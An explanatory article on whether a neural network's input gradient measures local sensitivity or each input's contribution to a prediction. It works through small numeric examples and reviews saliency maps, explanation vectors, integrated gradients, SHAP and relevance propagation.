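# What an input gradient measures: local sensitivity or evidence for a prediction

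## Class scores, gradients and two questions about a prediction

The input gradient of a neural network is the list of partial derivatives of one of its outputs with respect to every number in the input, evaluated at one particular input. Each derivative gives the rate at which the output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. With image classifiers, people often draw the gradient as a heatmap over the picture and read the bright spots as the reason for the prediction. Some researchers defend this reading. Others hold that the gradient explains a change in the output but not the output itself, and still others that sensitivity to change is the more useful thing to know. Much of the disagreement concerns two questions about a prediction that sound alike but can have different answers.

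### From pixels and words to class scores

A classifier takes in numbers and gives out numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). In the common 8-bit format for grey images, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A network that processes text first replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and then uses those numbers as an image classifier uses pixel values.

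The model outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, gives an example small enough to work out by hand, with a four-pixel image and the three classes cat, dog and ship. For each class, the linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The sum for the cat score is as follows.

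| Pixel | Value | Weight for "cat" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The products sum to −97.9, and adding the constant of 1.1 gives a cat score of −96.8. The same procedure with other weights gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the slide has 61.95, which leaves out the ship constant of −1.2). The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, which is dog. A deep network stacks many such sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, but it also produces one score per class.

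Scores can be any size and any sign. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_K))

Here S_c is the score of class c and K is the number of classes. The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on all the scores, so the probability of "dog" can rise because the cat score fell. Work on input gradients often starts from the score before the softmax. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take this score as the function to explain, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the score of whichever class the network predicts. There is a separate dispute about whether the probability would be a better choice.

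### The gradient and the backward pass

The partial derivative of a score with respect to one pixel is the change in the score per unit of change in that pixel, in the limit of small changes, with all other pixels fixed. For the four-pixel classifier, the derivatives of the cat score are the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and they are the same for every image.

In a deep network, the gradient of a class score differs from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the class score near a given image as a linear function whose weights are the gradient at that image. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), on a software library for explaining models, also describes the gradient as the coefficients of a linear approximation. Multiplying the gradient by a proposed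 change to the input therefore gives a first-order estimate of the change in the score.

How good the estimate is depends on the function and on the size of the step. Take an example from *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how computers calculate derivatives:

f(x₁, x₂) = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5

The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1.716 at this point. If x₂ goes from 5 to 5.01, the estimated rise is 0.0172 and the true rise is 0.0171. If x₂ goes from 5 to 6, the estimated rise is 1.72, but the true rise is only 1.32.

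The same function shows how one backward pass produces the whole gradient. The computer first evaluates the function and stores the intermediate results: ln 2 is 0.693, the product is 10, sin 5 is −0.959, and the output is 11.652. Then it works back from the output, multiplying derivatives along each path and adding the results when an input reaches the output by more than one path. The output's derivative is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. At x₁ = 2 the logarithm has slope 0.5, and the product has slope 5 in x₁, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −0.284, so the derivative is 1.716.

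The backward method saves little with two inputs, but it makes the calculation practical with 30,000, because the forward alternative tracks one input at a time and would need 30,000 runs. The survey reports that the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five times. Neither figure grows with the number of inputs. In the survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as the function itself, while nudging the variables numerically took 28.6 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, since the computer has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

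Networks are trained with the same procedure, called backpropagation. In training, the backward pass starts from the error to find the derivatives with respect to the weights. For an input gradient, the weights stay fixed, and the pass starts from a class score and continues back to the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues turn the gradient into a picture by dropping the signs. In a grey image, each pixel of the saliency map shows the absolute value of its derivative. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives and the map shows the largest absolute value, which reduces Hanada's 30,000 numbers to 10,000. A pixel whose increase would raise the score is therefore as bright as one whose increase would lower it equally fast. With text, each word has one derivative for each entry in its vector, and a common summary is the Euclidean length of the vector these derivatives form.

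### Which value would change the score fastest, and how much came from each

One question about a prediction is which input value would change the score fastest if varied slightly. The input gradient measures this local sensitivity directly. Another question is how much each value contributed to the score. A family of methods computes these contributions by dividing the score among the input values.

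Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a model that has nothing to do with images. It predicts a person's total capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar earns nearly ten times as much in the second investment as in the first, however much the person has already invested. Now suppose that x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. The capital comes to $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper mistakenly prints the second share as $1,000, but ten times $1,000 is $10,000, which also fits the total.) x₂ ranks first by slope, but x₁ ranks first by share, with 91 per cent of the capital. Both rankings are correct. They differ, even in this simple model, because a share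 is the slope multiplied by the amount invested, and x₁ is a hundred times as large as x₂.

The cat score splits in the same way. Pixel 4 has the steepest slope, 2.0, so brightening it by one unit would raise the cat score more than any other one-unit change. But pixel 4 is nearly black, so its product is only 4. The score of −96.8 is low almost entirely because of pixel 2, which is bright and has a negative weight. A saliency map of this image would show pixel 4 four times as bright as pixel 2.

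### Units and starting points

Slopes depend on the units of the input. If the second investment is written in thousands of dollars, x₂ becomes 1 and its coefficient becomes 10,000, so its slope is a thousand times larger although the investment is the same. Its share is still $10,000, because the amount shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of the slopes, as happens when only the first investment is written in thousands.

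| Unit of x₁ | Unit of x₂ | Slopes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | dollars | 1.05 and 10 | $105,000 and $10,000 |
| dollars | thousands | 1.05 and 10,000 | $105,000 and $10,000 |
| thousands | dollars | 1,050 and 10 | $105,000 and $10,000 |

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) distinguish sensitivity from contribution by their units. A sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution in units of output. The dependence on input units usually matters little for an ordinary photograph, because all pixels share one scale. Changing that scale from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every slope by 255 and leaves their order unchanged. The dependence matters more when the inputs are different kinds of quantity. One of the networks that Mamalakis and colleagues study counts atmospheric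 rivers, which are long bands of moist air, from maps of two wind components and water vapour. They divide each variable by its own standard deviation before training, so a slope in that network is a change in output per standard deviation of wind or vapour, and comparing the two depends on that choice of scale.

Shares have a weakness too, because they depend on a baseline, the reference input they are measured from. The $105,000 and $10,000 are measured from an investor who puts in nothing. If we instead compare the same person with someone who invests $95,000 in the first and nothing in the second, and so ends up with $99,750, the difference is $15,250. The first investment accounts for $5,250 of this and the second for $10,000, so x₂ now also has the larger share. Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including all zeros, the average input and a blurred copy of the image. The data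 format often determines the baseline implicitly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that multiplying the slope by the input value amounts to measuring from zero, and that zero means the average state when the inputs are normalised.

The gradient does not have this problem, because adding a constant to an input does not change a slope. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and finds that their gradient maps are identical.

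Even a careful account can leave out the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the two questions with Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. The slopes there are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, while the terms are 0 and 1, so they conclude that X₂ contributes the entire output of 1. This is correct if we measure contributions from an output of zero. If we measure them from the output at the all-zero input, neither variable contributes anything, because that input is the point being explained and Y is already 1 there.

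How much the two answers differ in a trained network is an empirical question. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model of three variables, and compared several explanation methods at 500 states. Scores based on the slope alone were almost uncorrelated with scores that weight the slope by the input value, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Part of the reason is that two of the three variables take both positive and negative values, and multiplying by a negative number flips the sign of the slope. When signs are ignored, which makes the comparison fairer, the correlation still reached no more than 0.35.

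Inconsistent terminology makes the two questions harder to keep apart. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and shares "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the terms for a linear model, calling the coefficient the global attribution and the coefficient times the input the local one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with text, uses "saliency" for the effect of each word on the prediction and distinguishes it from sensitivity, but a saliency map in the sense of Simonyan and colleagues shows sensitivity.

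### What a person checking a model needs to know

People examine a model's predictions partly because accuracy can mislead. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) warn that a high score on test data may come from artifacts in the data, and that in medicine or self-driving cars somebody has to make sure the model relies on the correct features. Suppose someone suspects that a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, and wants to know how much of the boat score came from the water. Adding up the shares for the water gives the answer, at least relative to a baseline. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that totalled shares in this way, inside the box around the object and over the rest of the picture. Adding up the slopes over the water instead gives the rate at which the boat score would change if all of the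 water brightened together.

"Relies on" can mean either thing, though, and an auditor of the investment forecast who confuses the two could check the wrong account first. If the auditor suspects that one of the two investments does not exist, they should start with the first account, even though the second has the steeper slope. The forecast drops from $115,000 to $10,000 without the first investment, but only to $105,000 without the second. If the worry is instead a $1,000 typing error in one of the entries, the auditor should start with the second account, despite its smaller share of the forecast, because the error would shift the forecast by $10,000 there and by only $1,050 in the first.

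## The case for reading the gradient as importance

If a slight change to a pixel would alter a classifier's output, the output depends on that pixel, and the larger the effect, the more the pixel matters. The gradient measures this effect for all pixels at once and needs no baseline. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues used gradients to explain single predictions from classifiers in general and checked the results against known chemistry. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks and used the resulting maps to find objects in photographs.

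### Sensitivity analysis before 2009

By the early 1990s, researchers were differentiating neural networks with respect to their inputs, often to decide which inputs to drop. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes how to compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input at every example in a data set, then summarise the results for each input. An input whose derivatives stay near zero across the data set is a candidate for removal. *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994) covers several such measures and adds a screening test that compares the saliency of each candidate input with that of an input known to be noise. Montavon and colleagues list medical diagnosis and ecology among the fields that regularly used sensitivity analysis.

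The name "saliency map" is also older than the image gradients it now usually refers to. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 PET scans of eight people's brains to predict how often they were moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a point as the change in the training error when that point is removed from the input. Retraining the network for each of nearly 35,000 points would have taken too long, so they estimated the change from first and second derivatives of the error. The largest salient region was the visual cortex. Their map therefore shows the estimated effect of removing each point on the error over the whole training set, not the sensitivity of any one prediction.

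### One explanation per case

These methods all produce one ranking for a whole data set. Baehrens and colleagues wanted an explanation for each case, because a feature can be decisive in one case and irrelevant in another. They illustrate this with two features and a class that fills a right-angled triangle. The features are equally useful for classifying the data as a whole, but along either short side the classification depends almost entirely on one feature, while along the long side it depends on both.

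Their solution is the explanation vector. For a problem with two classes, it is the gradient of the probability that the model assigns to the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀, where p(x) = P(Y = 1 | x)

The vector keeps its signs, unlike a saliency map. A positive entry means that a slight increase in the feature would make the positive class more likely. For problems with more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of the probability that the label is anything other than the predicted class, so a positive entry means that a slight increase in the feature would make the predicted class less likely.

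The signs are useful in a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, each with four petal and sepal measurements. The classifier has to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species grouped into one class. The explanation vectors show that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having a smaller petal area, and *Iris virginica* in having a larger one. A single ranking of the features would put petal size at the top without showing these opposite directions.

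### Turning a "two" into an "eight"

For an experiment with handwritten digits, Baehrens and colleagues used images of 16 by 16 pixels and a support vector machine, a type of classifier that outputs a class but no probability. It learned from 47 twos and 53 eights and then misclassified 5 per cent of 100 new digits. To get a probability that they could differentiate, they built a stand-in for the classifier. Each training digit votes for the class that the support vector machine assigns to it, and its vote counts for more the closer it is to the digit in question:

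p(eight | x) = (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over digits labelled eight) / (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all digits)

Here k is a bell-shaped curve of width σ. The stand-in's predictions matched the support vector machine's on 98 per cent of the test digits.

Baehrens and colleagues then changed each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector. Some of the twos turned into eights, as the vector added the missing lines and removed ink that belongs only to a two. One "two" was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and even there the vector showed sensibly what to add and remove. They read the vectors as reasons for the classifier's labels. On this reading, the classifier labelled a digit a two and not an eight because it lacked those lines. This reading has some merit, because missing ink is a real difference between a two and an eight, but if blank pixels have the value zero, multiplying slope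 by value gives them no share of the output.

The edits did not always work. Some eights never became twos, and Baehrens and colleagues suggest this is probably because they lie inside the cloud of eights. On the test digits, the vectors were less pronounced, and several twos did not lead directly to eights. They also computed each vector only once, at the original digit, so later steps used the gradient at that digit rather than at the edited image.

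A more basic limitation comes from the stand-in. Its derivative simplifies to

∇p = p(1 − p)(m₈ − m₂) / σ²

where m₈ is an average of the eights and m₂ an average of the twos, both weighted towards digits close to x. The explanation vector of a two is therefore an average eight minus an average two, multiplied by a number, so it is bound to contain the missing lines. The support vector machine affects the result only through the labels it assigns. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that two classifiers that agree on all labels would get exactly the same explanations from this method. The experiment shows that the vectors are a sensible guide to editing a digit, but it is weak evidence about how this particular classifier reached its decisions.

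### Mutagenic compounds

The chemistry experiment needed no stand-in because Baehrens and colleagues used Gaussian process classification, which gives a smooth probability at every point. They used it to predict which of 6,512 chemical compounds cause mutations in a standard laboratory test. The input for each compound was its counts of 142 molecular substructures, rescaled by their means and variances. They trained the model on 2,000 compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512.

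Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make compounds mutagenic, and that five others, called detoxicophores, counteract some of these. Nobody gave the model this information, but its gradients largely recovered it. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients, and they ranked near the top of all 142 substructures by average gradient, with a mean rank of 19. The five detoxicophores had negative gradients and a mean rank of 138.

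The exception among the toxicophores was aromatic nitrosamine, which ranked 81st. Few of the compounds contain it, and the training set had too few of those for the model to learn its effect. The gradients described the model correctly, but the model was wrong about the chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues note that gradients in general explain a model that "may or may not capture the true situation".

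Steroids are the best example of what explaining each case separately can add. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, make many compounds mutagenic. The gradient for the epoxide was positive in almost all the non-steroids that had one, but just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. This difference matches a 1983 finding that steroids are immune to the effect, and a single ranking of substructures would have missed it. The gradients also suggested that another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, is less harmful in steroids, which Baehrens and colleagues had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

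This is good evidence that gradients can guide changes to a compound, which is the use Baehrens and colleagues had in mind. Drug designers modify promising compounds, and a positive gradient for a substructure suggests that adding it will raise the predicted risk. This is only a first-order estimate, because the gradient describes tiny changes and a designer can only add a whole substructure. The evidence is weaker that gradients explain why the model flagged a particular compound. Every explanation vector has 142 entries, including entries for substructures that the compound does not contain. If a compound without an epoxide has a large positive gradient for epoxides, a designer should avoid adding one, but the model cannot have flagged the compound for containing an epoxide.

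### A zero gradient at the centre of a cluster

Baehrens and colleagues also describe a case in which the gradient fails. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal position matters for the classification. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero. The explanation vector for the most typical member of the class therefore makes the horizontal position look as irrelevant as the vertical one.

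The formula p = exp(−x₁²) reproduces the problem, where p is the probability of the middle class and x₁ is the horizontal distance from the centre. The vertical position x₂ does not affect p.

| Point | Probability p | Slope in x₁ | Slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 (centre) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0.5 | 0.78 | −0.78 | 0 |

The gradient identifies x₁ as the deciding feature at the less typical point but not at the centre, although x₁ decides the class at both.

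As a remedy, Baehrens and colleagues propose using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to find the direction in which a small step would most increase the probability of the other classes. Where the gradient is zero, this direction is the eigenvector of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, the Hessian of 1 − p at the centre has the entry 2 for x₁ and zeros everywhere else, so the method correctly identifies x₁. A step of 0.1 to the left or right raises the probability of the other classes by about 0.01. Because both directions have the same effect, the Hessian shows that x₁ matters but not whether its influence is positive or negative.

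The Hessian does not help where the probability is flat over a region, because the second derivatives are also zero there. For the stand-in classifier, Baehrens and colleagues suggest choosing a larger σ, which smooths the probability so that it slopes towards the class boundary. The gradient then describes a smoother function than the original classifier, and in one of their examples too large a σ made some vectors point the wrong way.

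A good classifier is often nearly certain about its clearest examples, and a probability close to 1 has little room to rise. The gradient can therefore be smallest where the evidence for the class is strongest, which is a serious problem for reading it as importance. Differentiating the score avoids the flattening caused by the softmax, but the score itself can also flatten near a maximum.

### From weights in a linear model to pixels on an object

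Simonyan and colleagues mention that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique, but they arrive at the gradient by a different argument. It concerns the class score, which they prefer because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The argument has four steps:

1. In a linear model, S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c, the size of each weight defines the importance of the corresponding pixel for class c.
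2. Close to a given image I₀, the score of a deep network is approximately linear too, S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, and the weights w are the gradient at I₀.
3. The size of each derivative therefore indicates which pixels "need to be changed the least" to affect the score the most.
4. "One can expect" these pixels to lie where the object is.

The linear approximation is mathematics and holds for any differentiable function.

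The claim about the smallest change follows from it, as the four-pixel cat classifier shows. Raising the cat score by 10 takes an increase of 5 in pixel 4, which has a weight of 2.0, or a decrease of 20 in pixel 2, which has a weight of −0.5. But the size of a slope doesn't account for the pixel's range. Lowering the score by 10 with pixel 4 alone would mean reducing its value from 2 to −3, which is impossible because the lowest value is 0, for black. In a deep network the slope can also change as the pixel changes, so the claim is strictly true only of tiny changes.

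Equating weights with importance in a linear model is a choice of definition, though Simonyan and colleagues call it "easy to see". Pixel 2 has a smaller weight than pixel 4 but contributes far more to the cat score. Even under this definition, the inputs need comparable scales. Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising them, and *Deep Learning for Tumor Classification in Imaging Mass Spectrometry* (2017) rescales each sensitivity by the standard deviation of its input. Pixels share a unit, but some vary more than others. If the corner of every picture in a collection is white, the corner pixel can have a large weight and still never contribute to a difference in score between two pictures.

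The linear model is also an odd starting point because its weights are the same for every image. Its saliency map for "cat" would therefore be identical for a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a ship and a blank page. Such a map describes the class and cannot locate an object in an image. A deep network's gradient does vary between images, so the bright spots in its map can move with the object. But this variation comes from the network's nonlinearity, and the linear example gives no reason to expect the bright spots to fall on the object.

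It is reasonable to expect the gradient to be largest on the object being classified, but this depends on assumptions about images and what networks learn from them. In photographs of dogs, the background varies but the dog is always there, so training should make the network sensitive to the dog and fairly insensitive to the lawn. The reasoning is less convincing for boats, because most photographs of boats also contain water.

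### What the localisation result shows

Simonyan and colleagues tested the hope in a competition. In symbols, with k for the colour channel, their saliency map at row i and column j is

M(i, j) = max over k of |w(i, j, k)|

Each map they display is the average of ten, made from different cropped or mirrored versions of the picture. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images labelled with the class of the object but not its location. The localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition competition, required both a class and a box around the object, with five attempts per image.

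To turn a map into a box, they took the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours, and the 30 per cent with the lowest as a sample of the background's. They then used these colours in GraphCut, a segmentation method, to separate the object from the background, and drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. They added the colour step because a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, in which case thresholding the map would miss the rest.

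| Entry | Trained with object locations | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | no | 46.4% |
| Their own entry from 2012 | yes | 50.0% |
| Winner, 2013 | yes | 29.9% |

The gradient method used no location data but still beat the same researchers' earlier, fully supervised method, which is good evidence that high gradients tend to fall on or near the object. Part of the remaining error comes from misclassification, since a box with the wrong class does not count. The correct class was not among the network's five guesses for 17.7 per cent of the validation images. If the rate was similar in the test images, the method found an acceptable box for about 65 per cent of the images that the network classified correctly.

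It is unclear how much of this success is due to the gradient. GraphCut also uses the picture's colours, and the paper does not report how well GraphCut performs from a simpler starting point, such as the middle of the picture, where photographers often place their subject.

Even a perfect box would not show what drove the decision. Suppose a boat score depends on two inputs, h for the hull and w for the water:

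S = 3h + w, at h = 0.2 and w = 0.9

The saliency map is three times as bright on the hull as on the water, so a box around the brightest area would enclose the boat. But measured from zero, the water contributes 0.9 of the score of 1.5, and the hull only 0.6. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on water could wrongly conclude from this map that it did not.

Comparing maps with boxes does not reveal such errors, because the boxes show where people see the object and contain no information about the network. If a network relied on the water, an accurate explanation would highlight the water, and the competition would count that as a mistake. The mutagenicity experiment also compared gradients with human knowledge rather than with the workings of the model. But that knowledge was about what happens when a substructure is present, which is much closer to what a gradient estimates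 than an object's outline is.

### From images to text

Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, appear to have been the first to apply the method to text. They ranked the words and sentences of film reviews by the size of a derivative. Like Simonyan and colleagues, they reasoned that the words with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most. They differentiated the training error the network would make if the correct label were the opposite of its prediction, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class score.

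In a follow-up, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) measured how much of the relevant information the top-ranked sentences contain. They trained a separate, simple classifier on full reviews and tested it on reviews it had not been trained on. It was right 83.04 per cent of the time when given the full reviews, 82.84 per cent when given only the top-ranked fifth of the sentences, and 73.20 per cent when given a random fifth.

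The ranking clearly finds informative sentences, but the test uses a different classifier, so it does not show that the original network relied on them. The ranking also depends on more than the gradient, because the derivative for a sentence is the dot product of the sentence's vector and the gradient with respect to that vector. Like the investment shares, this derivative combines slope and amount, so the result supports a measure of contribution at least as much as one of sensitivity.

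Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used the size of the plain derivative. In a single sentence, they describe it both as the sensitivity of the decision to a change in one entry of a word's vector and as how much that entry contributes to the decision. People still often treat sensitivity and contribution as the same thing. For example, the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a saliency map as showing pixels "colored by their contribution to the classification".

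Li and colleagues found a counterexample in their own results. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the derivatives were high only in the second half, about the plot. Given only "though the plot is interesting", the network confidently classified it as positive. The negative classification must therefore have come from the first half, where the derivatives were low. Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

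The method does much better when a network is close to linear. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) extends the usual reading of regression coefficients to partial derivatives. Hechtlinger reports finding no earlier use of these derivatives for interpretation, and so apparently did not know of the work by Baehrens and colleagues. Hechtlinger trained a network with two hidden layers to classify film reviews by the words they contain, coding each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Averaged over the test reviews, the derivative was highest for "excellent" (0.096) and lowest for "worst" (−0.160).

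Hechtlinger then replaced the network with a simple rule that adds up the average derivatives of the words in a review and calls the review positive if the sum is above zero. The rule agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 reviews, so the average derivatives account for nearly all of this network's decisions. Sensitivity and contribution are also equal here for every word in a review, because contribution is the slope times the input value, which is 1.

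## The case that the gradient explains a change in the score, not the score

Researchers who object to reading the gradient as an explanation mostly accept that it measures sensitivity correctly. They argue that someone who asks why a network detects a car in a picture wants the car score explained, whereas the gradient explains only how that score changes when the picture changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues make this argument in their tutorial on interpreting neural networks, and Ancona and colleagues draw the same distinction in their comparison of explanation methods.

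### What the squared derivatives add up to

Montavon and colleagues define the sensitivity score of an input value as its squared derivative, R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)². Added over all inputs, these scores give the squared length of the gradient:

R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = ‖∇f(x)‖²

The total measures how steep the function is at x. The value f(x) does not appear in it.

The squared derivatives divide up the increase in f from a small step. Suppose we move the input a short distance t in the direction in which f rises fastest. Each input value, with derivative g_i, then changes by t·g_i/‖g‖, which raises f by about t·g_i²/‖g‖. Its share of the total increase is its squared derivative divided by the sum of the squares.

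For the four-pixel cat classifier, the squares are 0.04, 0.25, 0.01 and 4.00, which add up to 4.30, so pixel 4 would produce 93 per cent of the rise in such a step. The cat score is −96.8, but it can't be worked out from these numbers, and an image with a score of +500 would have the same four squares. According to Montavon and colleagues, sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while most people want to know what makes it a car.

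Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a photograph of a rooster standing behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would reveal more of the bird and probably raise the rooster score. They therefore expect a sensitivity map to highlight the flowers, although flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The mathematics doesn't fully support this example, because painting feathers over the flowers changes many pixels together by large amounts, and the gradient describes only tiny changes. A network could be insensitive to slight changes in the flowers and still give the repainted picture a much higher score.

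### Directions in colour space and lost signs

In a colour image, the gradient gives each pixel a direction in colour space, such as more red and less green. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that this direction does not show whether a region contains evidence for or against the class. Suppose each colour channel runs from 0 to 1 and, at two pixels of different colours, a rooster score rises by 2 per unit of red and falls by 1 per unit of green or blue. We can measure each pixel's contribution relative to a mid-grey pixel, with 0.5 in each channel.

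| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Slopes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| reddish | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 2, −1, −1 | +1.4 |
| greenish | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 2, −1, −1 | −0.7 |

The gradient points towards red at both pixels. But the first pixel is already red and raises the score, while the second is green and lowers it.

A saliency map discards even the direction, because it shows only the largest absolute slope, which is 2 at both pixels. Ancona and colleagues leave saliency maps out of their experiments for this reason. In a 2017 paper, Samek and colleagues show the effect on text, using a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. For a post the network correctly assigned to medicine, relevance propagation, a method that divides up the score, marked words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" as supporting the topic and "astronaut" and "Shuttle" as opposing it. The sensitivity map could not separate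 the two groups because it contained only sizes, without signs.

Keeping the signs would solve only part of the problem, because the two coloured pixels have identical signed slopes but contributions of opposite sign.

### What a contribution requires

To explain a score, we first have to decide what to compare it with. Montavon and colleagues begin with a root point x̃, an input at which the score is zero, and write the score as a Taylor expansion around it:

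f(x) = R_1 + … + R_d + higher-order terms, where R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Each contribution is the slope at the root point multiplied by the distance from the root point to the image. Samek and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that Simonyan and colleagues also describe a Taylor series but take their derivatives at the image itself. In an expansion around the image, every distance is zero at the image, so every contribution is zero.

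The higher-order terms don't belong to any single input, and they can be large. Sarpong and Commey's running example is the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where its value is 1. The function has many root points. At the root point (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so the first-order terms account for none of the score. At (1, 0), the slopes are 0 and 1, as are the distances, so x₂ receives the whole score.

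A division leaves no remainder if it is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) for a stated baseline x′, which need not be a root point. Completeness is a modest requirement, because assigning the entire difference to the first pixel would satisfy it. Methods therefore need further rules for dividing the difference among the pixels.

Another example from Sarpong and Commey shows that the gradient alone does not satisfy completeness. The function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) has only one input, so that input must account for any change in the output. The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because it has almost levelled off by then.

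### Integrated gradients, SHAP and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

Adding up slopes along a path recovers the total rise, so the method is complete. In the levelling-off example, the average slope from 0 to 1 is 0.993, so the input gets the full 0.993. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), each slope grows evenly from 0 to 1, so each input contributes ½. Computing the average usually takes 20 to 300 backward passes.

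SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. It starts with every feature absent, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the score. A feature's contribution is its average change over all possible orders. With x₁x₂, whichever input is added second contributes the whole score of 1, so each input's average is again ½. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so most software uses only a sample. The user also has to define "absent", for example by substituting values from a baseline or from other examples in the data.

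Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score by working backwards through the network. The output neuron's relevance is the whole score. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its weighted sum. If one neuron contributed 3 and another contributed 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The contributions at the input add up to f(x), apart from any relevance that goes to the neurons' constants or to a small term that prevents division by zero. The method implicitly compares the score with zero.

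### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global", referring to distance from the input. Slopes describe infinitesimally small changes around the input, while contributions compare it with a baseline that may be far away. Both kinds of attribution explain a single prediction, so "global" here does not mean "over the whole data set".

In 2015, Samek and colleagues already called sensitivity maps local and relevance propagation global, in the same sense as Ancona and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey, however, call every method that explains one prediction local, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

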